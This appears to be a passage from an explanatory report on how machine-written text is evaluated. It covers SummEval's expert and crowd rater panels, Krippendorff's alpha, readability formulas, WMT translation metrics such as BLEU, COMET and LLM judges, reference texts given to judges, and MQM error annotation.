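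The objection is stronger for the judge's rankings of the human stories. The judge's tau of 0.23 on creativity might rise to a respectable level with ten readers per story, and its tau of 0.01 on surprise could mean only that the readers disagreed about what was surprising. But noise in the readers' ratings can't explain why the judge gave every AI story a 5.

### What the counts can measure

These statistics are useful when a developer wants to measure the specific feature they count. Distinct n-grams and syntactic templates can show whether a new version of a model repeats itself more than the old one, and the search behind the Creativity Index can find long copied passages.

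Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is to read. The Flesch–Kincaid formula gives a US school grade:

Grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The Gunning Fog index combines sentence length with the share of words with three or more syllables. A health service could use this index or the Flesch–Kincaid grade to spot leaflets too difficult for many patients. Neither measures quality. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) calculated average Flesch–Kincaid grades of 12.2 for five news texts and 7.2 for five literary passages by writers such as Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf.

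The formulas also can't detect errors of fact. "The bridge will close in March for eight months of repairs" has 11 words and 12 syllables, which gives a grade of 1.6. Changing "months" to "weeks" makes the sentence false but doesn't change the grade. Combining many counts doesn't solve this. Haldar and colleagues fitted a formula to 13 surface features of the SummEval summaries, including sentence length, punctuation and repeated word pairs. Its alpha with the experts was 0.14 for coherence and below zero for consistency, fluency and relevance.

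## SummEval: experts and crowdworkers rate the same summaries

A rater panel is the group of people whose ratings serve as the standard for a set of texts. Most tests of LLM judges rely on one, and a panel can also replace the judge. SummEval, the collection of news summaries used in several of the experiments above, has two panels, one of experts and one of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Both panels scored the same summaries on the same criteria, but there is almost no agreement between their scores.

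### How the panels worked

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected 1,600 summaries, one by each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. The systems date from 2017 to 2019 and made cruder mistakes than today's LLMs. Raters read an article, then a small group of its summaries in random order, always including the one published with the article. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance (whether it contains the important information and nothing else) and consistency (whether the article supports every statement).

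Five crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and three experts scored every summary. The crowdworkers each had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97% or more, lived in the US, the UK or Australia, and earned about $12 an hour. The experts had all written papers on summarization, though one expert's was an undergraduate thesis. Only the experts had a second round, in which they rechecked scores that differed by more than two points and could see each other's scores.

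Other projects test their raters first. *UniSumEval* (2024) accepted only crowdworkers who got full marks on ten comprehension questions that resembled the real task, and used attention checks during the work. Its ratings of 2,025 summaries cost over $30,000, or about $15 per summary.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement within each panel with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and can penalize large disagreements more than small ones:

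α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same text. D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole set, which is the value expected if the scores had nothing to do with the texts.

Suppose two raters give four summaries the scores 5 and 4, 4 and 4, 2 and 3, and 1 and 1. D_o is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The eight scores make 28 pairs with an average squared difference of 4.57, so alpha is 1 − 0.5/4.57 = 0.89. Now suppose all four summaries are good, and the scores are 5 and 4, 4 and 4, 5 and 5, and 4 and 5. D_o is still 0.5 because the raters are as close to each other as before, but D_e falls to 0.57 and alpha to 0.13. Alpha is lower because the summaries differ so little that the raters' small disagreements are nearly as large as the differences between texts.

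The crowdworkers' alpha was 0.49. The experts' was 0.41 after the first round and 0.71 after the second. Squaring the disagreements helps to explain this jump. A four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement, so correcting a few large ones can raise alpha a lot.

The crowdworkers agreed with each other more than the experts did at first. But when Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores within each panel, the correlation between the panels was close to zero. One example was a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. The experts gave a good summary of it 5.0 on every criterion, while the crowdworkers gave the summary between 3.4 and 3.8. Another summary got the facts right but ended a sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.2 and 2.8.

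### One judge compared with both panels

Narayanan had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, score all 1,600 summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average scores. The figures are Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves instead of their ranks.

| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
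| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would think this judge fairly good after testing it against the experts, but would reject it after testing it against the crowdworkers. The experts predict the crowd's scores no better than the judge does, so a weak judge can't explain the low correlations with the crowd. Across six versions of the model, from 0.5B to 32B parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.05.

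All six judges belong to one model family, but Haldar and colleagues found a similar split with Google's Gemma 3 and a newer Qwen model. Both models agreed much better with the experts than with the crowd on every criterion except fluency. Alpha between the two panels was near zero for coherence and relevance and about −0.4 for consistency and fluency. It was negative because the crowdworkers most often gave 4 on every criterion, while the experts usually gave 5 for consistency and fluency. Alpha, unlike correlation, penalizes this difference in level.

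The halo effect that Fabbri and colleagues suspected, in which a rater's overall impression of a summary shapes all four scores, can't be the main problem. If it were, the two panels' overall scores should agree, but Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.07 between them. The crowdworkers' scores on different criteria do correlate with each other somewhat more than the experts' do.

### Variation between systems and between articles

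To find out what each panel's scores depend on, Narayanan calculated how much of their variation goes with the system that wrote the summary and how much with the article. The measure is called eta squared:

η² = variation between group averages / total variation

In a small example, two systems each summarize the same two articles. The first system's summaries score 4 and 5, and the second's score 2 and 3. The overall average is 3.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 5. If each score is replaced with its system's average (4.5 or 2.5), the squared distances add up to 4. Differences between systems therefore account for 4/5, or 80%, of the variation. The same calculation with article averages gives 20%.

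| Criterion | Experts, by system | Experts, by article | Crowd, by system | Crowd, by article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 30% | 14% | 0.6% | 13% |
| Consistency | 34% | 5% | 1.0% | 16% |
| Fluency | 24% | 9% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Relevance | 18% | 23% | 1.2% | 15% |
| Expected from random scores | 0.9% | 6% | 0.9% | 6% |

The experts' scores clearly separate the systems. Their average coherence scores, for example, range from 2.28 for the worst system to 4.18 for the best. The crowd's scores separate the systems no better than random numbers would.

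Differences between articles account for at most 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, and would account for 6% if the scores were random. Narayanan's claim that the ratings vary mainly by article is therefore too strong. Most of the variation is specific to individual summaries. The five crowdworkers agree on these differences between summaries, but the experts' ratings don't show the same differences, and summary length doesn't explain them.

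This strange pattern may mean that the crowdworkers shared a standard nobody has identified, but a mistake in the data could also produce it. If the crowd's scores were attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still appear to agree with each other, scores would still vary a little by article, and all the systems would look alike. Narayanan's copy of the data reproduces the published alphas, but alpha would not reveal such a mix-up because it only compares scores attached to the same summary. There is no direct evidence of a mix-up, but the original task records could show whether one happened.

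### From one expert to three

Averaging several raters' scores cancels some of their individual errors. The formula used above for the reliability of the story readers' ratings, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, shows how much this helps. On coherence, one SummEval expert has a reliability of 0.559, so the average of three has:

R = 3 × 0.559 / (1 + 2 × 0.559) = 1.677 / 2.118 ≈ 0.79

The average of seven experts' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.90. On coherence, one crowdworker's ratings have a reliability of 0.493, and the average of five crowdworkers' ratings has a reliability of 0.83, slightly higher than that of the three experts.

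But a reliable average can still lack validity. Suppose five raters love football and give a high score to every summary of a football match. They agree, so their average is very reliable. But every system summarized the same matches and so gets the same average score.

The usual correction for noise makes little difference. Dividing the judge's correlation with the crowd on coherence by the square root of the crowd's reliability raises it only from 0.030 to 0.033. The corrected figure estimates the judge's correlation with a very large panel of the same kind, so using a thousand crowdworkers instead of five would barely help.

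### Other differences between the panels

The panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, so the results don't show that expertise caused the split. The second round also makes the experts look more reliable than they are, because the Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters err independently. If one expert's reliability is the second-round alpha of 0.71, the formula gives 0.88 for three experts, compared with 0.68 using the first-round alpha of 0.41. The true figure is probably between the two, since the second round removed careless mistakes as well as differences of opinion.

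The experts' second round is unlikely to explain the gap between their scores and the crowdworkers'. They were instructed to recheck only scores that differed by more than two points on the five-point scale, so most of their scores probably didn't change. Comparing the crowdworkers' scores with the experts' first-round scores would test this.

The larger limitation is that all of this comes from one dataset. Narayanan checked 13 collections used to test LLM judges, and only SummEval allowed the whole comparison for individual texts. Most of the others don't identify two separate panels, so many of them could contain a similar split that no one can see. In two sets of safety ratings, DICES-350 and DICES-990, separate panels did rate the same texts, but all the texts come from one system, so they can't be used to test whether a panel separates systems. A similar split was found earlier in machine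 translation, where professional translators who marked errors ranked systems very differently from crowdworkers.

### Crowdworkers in other studies

A good approval record doesn't guarantee careful reading. *LongEval* (2023) planted errors in summaries and asked raters to detect them. Crowdworkers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification were right 62% of the time, compared with 90% for freelancers with professional writing experience. Agreement among three raters, measured with a version of kappa, was 0.15 for the crowdworkers and 0.71 for the freelancers. If we treat these kappas as reliabilities, it would take about 40 crowdworkers to match three freelancers, even assuming the crowdworkers' errors cancel out.

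An older experiment, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), is often cited as proof that crowdworkers can't judge machine text. It asked 780 crowdworkers whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a machine. They were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, where they did no better than guessing. Brief training raised accuracy on GPT-3 to 55% at most. Some raters took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, others as a sign of a machine.

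This is weak evidence about quality ratings, because a reader can fail to identify the author and still notice that a recipe makes no sense. The raters' explanations are more worrying, because in a sample of 150, comments about form, such as grammar and style, were nearly twice as common as comments about content. Modern LLMs rarely make grammatical mistakes, so raters who look mainly at form will miss most of what is wrong with the models' texts.

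Crowdworkers can also ask an LLM to do the work. In a survey by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 2026), 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had noticed LLM use. Among those with over five years of experience, 60% had. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used LLMs to produce text. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in some of their own answers.

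These figures are about written answers, and clicking a number from 1 to 5 is easier than consulting a chatbot. LLM use also can't explain the SummEval result, since the ratings date from 2020. But LLM use by raters is a serious risk for any new panel meant to test an LLM judge. If the raters paste the texts into a chatbot, the developer is comparing one LLM with another, and high agreement is little evidence that the judge matches human ratings.

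### Repeating a human evaluation

If a panel's result is sound, another team should be able to get a similar one. In the ReproHum project, several labs repeat published human evaluations to see how often the results are similar. Belz and colleagues estimated in 2023 that as few as 5% of papers could be repeated without significant barriers, or 20% with help from the original researchers. Researchers trying to repeat studies have also found faulty rating forms, as well as raters or data that were excluded without good reason.

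Many papers don't describe their panels well enough for anyone to try. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people rated long machine-written texts. They looked for 20 details of the procedure and counted any mention of a detail as reporting it. Even by this generous standard, half of the papers reported seven or fewer. Nearly a quarter didn't say how many raters there were, and only 46% reported agreement between raters. The most common number of raters was three.

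Mei and colleagues report their agreement on yes-or-no questions inconsistently. It is 81% in their methods section but 73% in the short description of their procedure that they offer as a model for others to copy.

### Designing a panel

Planted errors are a better entry test for raters than approval rates, because they check the skill the job requires. SummEval's crowdworkers had excellent approval rates, yet there was a problem with their scores. A developer can also run a small pilot that includes deliberately damaged texts, and calculate η² to see whether the raters' scores separate these from the originals. Such a pilot would have exposed SummEval's problem early, whether it came from the raters or the data.

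Scoring a single essay fairly takes several raters, but comparing systems usually calls for more texts rather than more raters per text. One rater has a reliability of 0.56 on coherence. At that reliability, a developer who can pay for 300 ratings per system gets a margin of error about 30% smaller for the system's average by having one person rate each of 300 summaries than by having three people rate each of 100. Each rater should rate the same number of summaries from every system, so that a harsh rater doesn't lower one system's average more than the others. Several raters should score the same few dozen summaries so that the developer can measure agreement.

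A power analysis estimates how many texts a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. None of the 284 papers used one to choose its sample size. For two systems that summarize the same articles, the usual formula is:

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

Here d is the true difference between the systems' average scores, and s is the standard deviation, across articles, of the difference between their scores. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of a result significant at the 5% level. If s is 1 point, detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes 196 articles, and detecting 0.1 takes 784. The median study that Mei and colleagues reviewed had people rate 170 texts. Even if both systems had summarized the same 170 articles, such a study would miss a difference of 0.1 points about three times in four.

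Raters should score alone before they discuss the scores. Discussion can then correct mistakes, as in *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), where three raters re-examined scores that differed by two points or more. Keeping the scores from before the discussion makes it possible to measure how much the raters agreed independently.

Researchers should also publish each rater's scores separately and say who the raters were. "Expert" is a loose term. SummEval's experts were summarization researchers, and editors or ordinary newspaper readers might have wanted something else from a summary.

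## Machine translation and the use of reference texts

A panel has to read every new text, but a reference text can be reused for years. Researchers in machine translation have used references this way for decades. They also have the longest record of testing scoring methods against human judgments, because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs such a test every year.

### Scoring a sentence with BLEU

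BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, measures how much of a translation's wording also appears in a reference. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n words, for each length from 1 to 4:

p_n = (the translation's n-grams that match the reference) / (all n-grams in the translation)

An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. Without it, the translation "the the the the" would get a perfect single-word score against any reference containing "the". If the reference contains "the" once, clipping reduces that score to 1/4.

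A very short translation could still do well by including only words that are sure to match, so BLEU also has a brevity penalty (BP):

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

Here c is the number of words in the translation and r is the number in the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference for a French sentence is "The bridge will shut for eight months from March", which has nine words. These are the scores of three translations, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

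| Translation | p_1 | p_2 | p_3 | p_4 | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge will shut for eight weeks from March | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 1 | 66 |
| Starting in March, the bridge will be closed for eight months | 7/11 | 4/10 | 2/9 | 0/8 | 1 | 0 |
| The bridge will shut for eight months | 7/7 | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 0.75 | 75 |

Only the second translation is accurate and complete. It shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so p_4 and the score are both 0. Many programs replace a p_4 of 0 with a small number. Under the default rule of SacreBLEU, a standard program, this translation would score 24, still far below the one with the wrong length of closure. The third translation leaves out the starting date but gets the highest score, even after the brevity penalty.

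BLEU can also take several references and count a match with any of them. Adding "From March the bridge will be closed for eight months" as a second reference raises the accurate translation's score from 0 to 79 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. The score of a single sentence therefore depends heavily on which good translation is used as the reference. BLEU pools the counts from all the sentences in a test set, which reduces the effect of this choice on the overall score.

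### Other ways to compare a text with a reference

Researchers use ROUGE mostly for summaries. It measures the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the new text, so it penalizes omissions more than additions. One version instead uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

chrF compares runs of up to six characters instead of whole words. "Closing" then gets partial credit against "closed", which is useful in languages where words have many endings. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word, in its context, into a list of numbers, and pairs it with the most similar word in the other text. This lets "closed" match "shut", but "weeks" is also quite similar to "months".

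Learned metrics are trained graders, fitted to human judgments. COMET-22 uses a multilingual language model to turn the source text, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers. Another part of the network, trained on human ratings from past WMT tests, turns these lists into a score. MetricX-25 starts from Gemma 3 12B, an open LLM from Google, and is trained on ratings from 2015 to 2023 to output a number instead of text.

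Unlike simple formulas, learned metrics contain a language model, so they can recognize a paraphrase. They don't follow instructions as an LLM judge does, so a developer who wants to score a different quality has to train a new metric on new ratings. Some learned metrics, such as COMETKiwi, need no reference and compare the translation directly with the source.

### How WMT tests scoring methods

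For the 2025 test, about 20 systems translated the same texts in each of 16 language pairs. The texts included news, short stories, social media posts and video transcripts. Human annotators rated the translations, and the organizers compared their ratings with the scores from 48 automatic methods, including 12 general-purpose LLMs given a standard prompt and no reference translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

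At the system level, a method gets credit for each pair of translation systems:

Credit = 1 − |p_h − p_m|

Here p_h and p_m are p-values from a test of whether the first system is better than the second, using the human ratings for p_h and the method's scores for p_m. If the human ratings clearly favor the first system (p_h = 0.01), a method that agrees (p_m = 0.03) gets 0.98, and one that can't separate the systems (p_m = 0.50) gets 0.51.

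At the segment level, the method must rank two translations of the same passage, usually a paragraph, or rate them as tied. Its accuracy is the share of pairs on which it matches the human ratings. The organizers treat small differences in a method's scores as ties, using a threshold chosen to suit each method.

These are some of the averages for the 14 language pairs that had references:

| Method | Type | System level | Segment level |
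|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI's o3) | LLM judge with references | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| YiSi-1 | similar to BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| chrF | formula | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| BERTScore | word similarity | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| BLEU | formula | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| MetricX-25, with references | learned metric | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| COMET-22 | learned metric | 0.71 | 0.54 |
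| Sentinel-cand | control: sees only the translation | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Sentinel-src | control: sees only the source | 0.51 | 0.19 |

### Why BLEU beat COMET

Strong LLM judges ranked the systems best. The surprise was that old formulas beat learned metrics, which had done better in recent years.

This is partly because some developers had tuned their translation systems to a learned metric, for example by using it as a reward in training. Such a system can score higher on the metric than its quality justifies. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems whose developers probably hadn't done this, COMET-22 rose from 0.71 to 0.77, level with BLEU. MetricX-25 with references rose from 0.73 to 0.75, and chrF stayed at 0.79. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned of a similar bias toward systems that use metrics to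 choose among several drafts. They published their automatic ranking only as a stopgap until the human one was ready.

Tuning explains why BLEU led COMET-22, but not why COMET-22 failed to regain its lead. The 2025 passages were longer and harder than before and covered more languages, so they may have differed too much from the data that learned metrics were trained on. The organizers also had people rate only the half of the passages on which the translations differed most according to chrF, which may have helped methods that compare wording.

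### Why LLM judges did badly on single passages

Methods that use references came out ahead in the segment-level results, but the margins were small. YiSi-1 led COMET-22 by only two points and matched human judgments on little more than half the pairs. Sentinel-cand was only seven points behind, although it can't assess a translation's accuracy because it isn't given the source.

Claude 4 ranked systems well, so it is strange that its 0.35 is below the roughly 0.40 expected from picking a winner at random for every pair. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a passage the same score, so its 0.19 is the share of pairs on which the human ratings tied. A random pick would be right on half of the other 81%, or about 40% of all pairs.

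Lavie and colleagues don't explain this result, but tied scores are a likely cause. If Claude 4 gave many translations the same score, as Llama 3.3 70B did with the AI stories, each tie would have counted as an error unless the human scores were also tied. The organizers' threshold can only add ties, so it would not have prevented these errors.

Another of their tests, which fits this explanation, measured how well each method could find translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100, using the best cutoff for each method. Claude 4 had the best average of any automatic method over six language pairs. On translations into Serbian, where some systems used the wrong alphabet, its F1 score (which combines the share of bad translations found with the share of flagged ones that were bad) was 73%, compared with 18% for BLEU and 86% for a second human annotator. So Claude 4 can recognize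 a terrible translation of a single passage, even if its scores are too coarse to rank two decent ones.

### How large a difference matters

Lavie and colleagues also estimated how far apart two systems' scores must be for an 80% chance that people would find a significant difference. They estimated 3.0 points for BLEU, 2.8 for chrF, 0.017 for COMET-22 and 6.1 for GPT-4.1. Researchers have often treated half a BLEU point as an improvement, but it takes about 0.9 points just to be confident that a difference in BLEU isn't due to the choice of test sentences.

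### The 2026 test

The next edition took place in Budapest in October 2026. The conference program in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings under the title "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". In 2025, small open models with a standard prompt had been poor judges, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring 0.66 at the system level and Mistral 7B 0.53.

A more demanding prompt may partly explain the change. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues asked open LLMs with fewer than 30 billion parameters to mark errors and write a corrected translation as well as give a score. These models ranked translation systems better than traditional neural metrics did.

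Some developers have stopped using learned metrics. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, cites the 2025 test as evidence that metrics like MetricX no longer correlate well with human ratings. It instead uses GPT-5.6 Sol without references and averages separate scores for accuracy of meaning and fluency. The 2025 results support this choice for ranking systems but not for scoring single passages, where MetricX-25 beat all 12 LLMs that had only the standard prompt.

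### What a reference offers and where it fails

A formula that compares a text with a fixed reference gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. Anyone can read the reference and see why a text scored badly, and no provider can change the standard by updating a model. MetricX-25 also did better with references in 2025, scoring 0.73 at the system level and 0.54 at the segment level, compared with 0.68 and 0.52 for a version without them.

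These benefits depend on the quality of the reference. Professional translators wrote the 2025 references, which were rated by annotators alongside the machine translations and ranked on the same terms. The reference came first in five language pairs but in the middle in three others, for example between 9th and 11th of 19 for English to Russian and between 11th and 13th of 19 for English to Chinese. When several systems are better than the reference, a formula that rewards closeness to it can penalize them for being better.

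The system-level results of BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 were about 0.15 to 0.16 lower on the three language pairs with the worst references than on the five with the best. COMET-22, which also uses the source text, fell by only 0.04, while several LLM judges that used no references improved by 0.11 to 0.20. The two groups also contained different languages. Small LLMs probably know Russian and Chinese better than Estonian and Icelandic, which could explain much of their improvement but can't explain why the first four metrics got worse.

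Outside translation, machine text can also be better than a professional reference. For *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected stories, essays, reports and contracts by professional writers and built writing tasks to fit them. They compared each human text with answers from three LLMs in a blind comparison. In 10.5% of cases an LLM's answer was better, so they made it the new reference. Basing the tasks on the human texts should have given those texts an advantage, though each was up against three LLM answers.

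The WMT (2026) task description allows three types of reference: human translations, machine translations corrected by a person, and fully automatic translations. A corrected translation usually keeps much of the machine's wording, so a formula like BLEU will tend to favor the system that produced the first draft.

### BLEU as a training signal

*BLEUBERI* (2025) tested BLEU as a training reward for answers to open-ended chatbot requests, even though BLEU is weak on single sentences and good answers to such requests vary even more than translations do. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to the same request, a program scores each one, and the model's weights are then changed to make the better-scoring answers more likely. Here the program scored each answer by its BLEU match with a single reference answer.

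Copying the wording of a single reference risked making the model less creative. On creative tasks, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way scored 66.7, compared with 67.2 when a trained grader supplied the reward and 60.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. Random rewards brought no meaningful gain on general instructions, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. Replacing BLEU with BERTScore worked about as well, as did using references written entirely by LLMs.

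This doesn't show that BLEU can tell whether a single answer is good. Training uses thousands of comparisons, and the reward only has to be higher for better answers on average, much as BLEU can rank systems while misjudging many of their sentences. The creativity scores also don't show whether the model's answers became more like each other. As with COMET, a developer who trains a model on BLEU needs another method to test it.

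### Giving the reference to an LLM judge

An LLM judge's prompt can also include a reference. For example, separately written solutions helped GPT-4 judge answers to Zheng and colleagues' math questions.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested this on much longer texts. Their collection, LongJudgeBench, has 1,966 texts that average over 9,000 tokens, with expert judgments. Eight judges (one of them a model that appears twice, with and without reasoning) scored the texts with no help, with a rubric, with a reference, and with both. These are the averages over the eight judges:

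| Task | No help | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the final answer of a long solution | 55% | 55% | 82% |
| Research reports, plain text | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| Research reports, original layout | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| Systematic reviews in medicine, insight | 52% | 48% | 50% |

Across these tasks, references raised average accuracy from 53% to 59%, but about three quarters of the gain came from checking answers. With a reference, the judge only has to see whether two answers match, which is much easier than solving the problem. On the medical reviews, where judges had to choose the more insightful of two texts, references didn't help. A good review may contain insights that the reference lacks. The collection also includes creative writing, but no suitable references exist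 for it.

For research reports, a rubric helped more than a reference. Using both was slightly worse on average than using a reference alone, partly because long prompts sometimes exceeded a model's limit and the researchers counted these failures as errors. Surveys averaged nearly 29,000 tokens before any reference was added, so prompt length may explain some of the poor results on them.

TASER, a method that uses OpenAI's o3 to judge translations, scored 0.55 at the segment level in the WMT results when run in the version designed to use references, and 0.50 in the version without them. Most of that lead probably comes from some difference between the versions other than the references, because the first version also led by 0.53 to 0.49 on the two language pairs that had no references.

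### Judges that disagree with the reference

A reference can serve as a fixed standard only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 13 judges false reference answers to factual questions. The judges had to mark answers as correct or incorrect according to the reference. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the researchers replaced the original reference, Gianluigi Buffon, with Joyce John II, a name from another question. A judge should then pass an answer naming Joyce John II and fail one naming Buffon.

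The table shows accuracy on science questions (SciQ) and on questions that include recent facts (FreshQA), with the original references and with random replacements.

| Judge | SciQ, original | SciQ, replaced | FreshQA, original | FreshQA, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 96.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 97.1% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 98.1% | 69.7% |
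| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 97.7% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 97.6% | 95.1% |

A judge that rejected both answers would score 50%, because only one of the two matches the reference. The largest drops occurred on answers that matched the false reference, which judges often marked as wrong, but Llama 3.3 70B's score of 36.2% means that it also accepted some answers that the reference contradicted. More plausible replacements, such as another famous goalkeeper, usually caused fewer errors. When the false reference matched the answer the judge itself would give, the drop nearly disappeared, which suggests that the judges could do the task but relied on what they had learned in training over the reference.

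Lee and colleagues found that larger models weren't reliably better, and that detailed instructions, examples and requests to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the tests, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost far less than the non-reasoning version, so the problem may be much smaller in current reasoning models.

When a reference contradicts what a judge learned in training, ignoring the reference helps if the reference is wrong. But if the judge's knowledge is out of date, for example because a country has since elected a new president, the judge may fail every correct answer, and the low scores will look like a fault in the model under test. Developers can check for this by replacing the references for a few dozen questions with false ones and seeing whether the judge's verdicts change to match.

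## Professional annotators who mark errors

A professional translator can judge a translation without a reference text by comparing it with the source and marking its errors. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that EU-funded projects developed between 2012 and 2018, turns these marks into a score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted MQM to WMT's translations and set the error weights that are now standard.

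### From marks to a score

Annotators highlight each error, then choose its type and severity. The main types are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. An error is major if it may mislead the reader or appears in a prominent part of the text, and minor if it is noticeable but doesn't mislead.

Suppose a French notice says that a bridge will close in March for eight months of repairs, that buses will use the tunnel, and that cyclists can take the ferry for free. A system translates it like this: "The bridge will close in March for eight weeks of repairs. Buses will make usage of the tunnel. Cyclists can take the ferry ." An annotator might mark four errors:

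| Error | Type | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "weeks" instead of "months" | accuracy (mistranslation) | major | 5 |
| "for free" is missing | accuracy (omission) | major | 5 |
| "make usage of" | style (awkward) | minor | 1 |
| space before the last period | fluency (punctuation) | minor | 0.1 |

The score is the sum, 11.1, and lower is better. If a second annotator calls the omission minor, that annotator's total is 7.1. If a third overlooks it, the total is 6.1. The paragraph's final score is the average of the three, 8.1.

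Annotators mark at most five errors per segment (usually a sentence or a paragraph), each worth up to 5 points, so the worst score is 25. If a passage is too garbled to pick out separate errors, they give it a single mark worth 25.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it separated the systems well while keeping their ranking stable. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) later provided some independent support for this choice. Its annotators marked errors and also gave an overall score, and scores computed from the marked errors matched the overall scores best when a major error had a weight of 4.8.

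Because the score is a sum, it grows with length. A paragraph with two major errors scores 10, and a text containing that paragraph twice scores 20. This doesn't matter when every system translates the same texts, but it makes scores for different texts hard to compare.

### Professionals and crowdworkers

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in ten translations of each of WMT's 2020 English–German and Chinese–English test sets. Some of the translations were by people. Three annotators from a pool of six per language pair marked each segment. The researchers also had other professionals and crowdworkers give overall scores from 0 to 6, and compared the error annotations and scores with WMT's original ratings. Those ratings came from crowdworkers for Chinese–English and from a mix of researchers and translators for English–German.

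The published rankings show how many pairs of translations each group put in the same order as the MQM annotators did:

| Raters and method | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's original raters, 0–100 | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowdworkers, 0–6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0–6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

For Chinese–English, WMT's original ratings did no better than chance. They ranked a professional human translation last of nine, while the MQM annotators ranked it above every machine translation.

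Professionals who gave only an overall score ranked the systems almost exactly as the error markers did, so the raters' expertise seems to have mattered more than whether they marked errors. But the professionals rated each segment three times, the crowdworkers rated it once, and WMT's original raters covered only some of the segments, so part of the difference between the professionals and the other raters could be noise.

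Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM is still needed to separate close systems. They cite two Chinese–English systems that were only 0.04 points apart on the 0–6 scale but further apart in MQM. But the scales have different lengths. As a share of the distance between the best and worst translations, the gap was 9% on the 0–6 scale and 12% in MQM, so MQM separated the two systems only slightly better.

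The study also found that most automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than WMT's own human ratings did. Among the machine systems alone, the WMT ratings had a Kendall's tau with MQM of about 0.33 for English–German and 0.29 for Chinese–English, going by the published rankings. The metrics averaged 0.64 and 0.44. These averages fell to 0.12 and 0.16 when the researchers added human translations, which were better than the machine translations but which the metrics failed to rank higher.

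That human lead has since shrunk or disappeared, at least for some languages. *REBEAL* (2026) applies the same weights to WMT's annotations from 2022 to 2024 and argues that human references are no longer the best translations.

### Error Span Annotation

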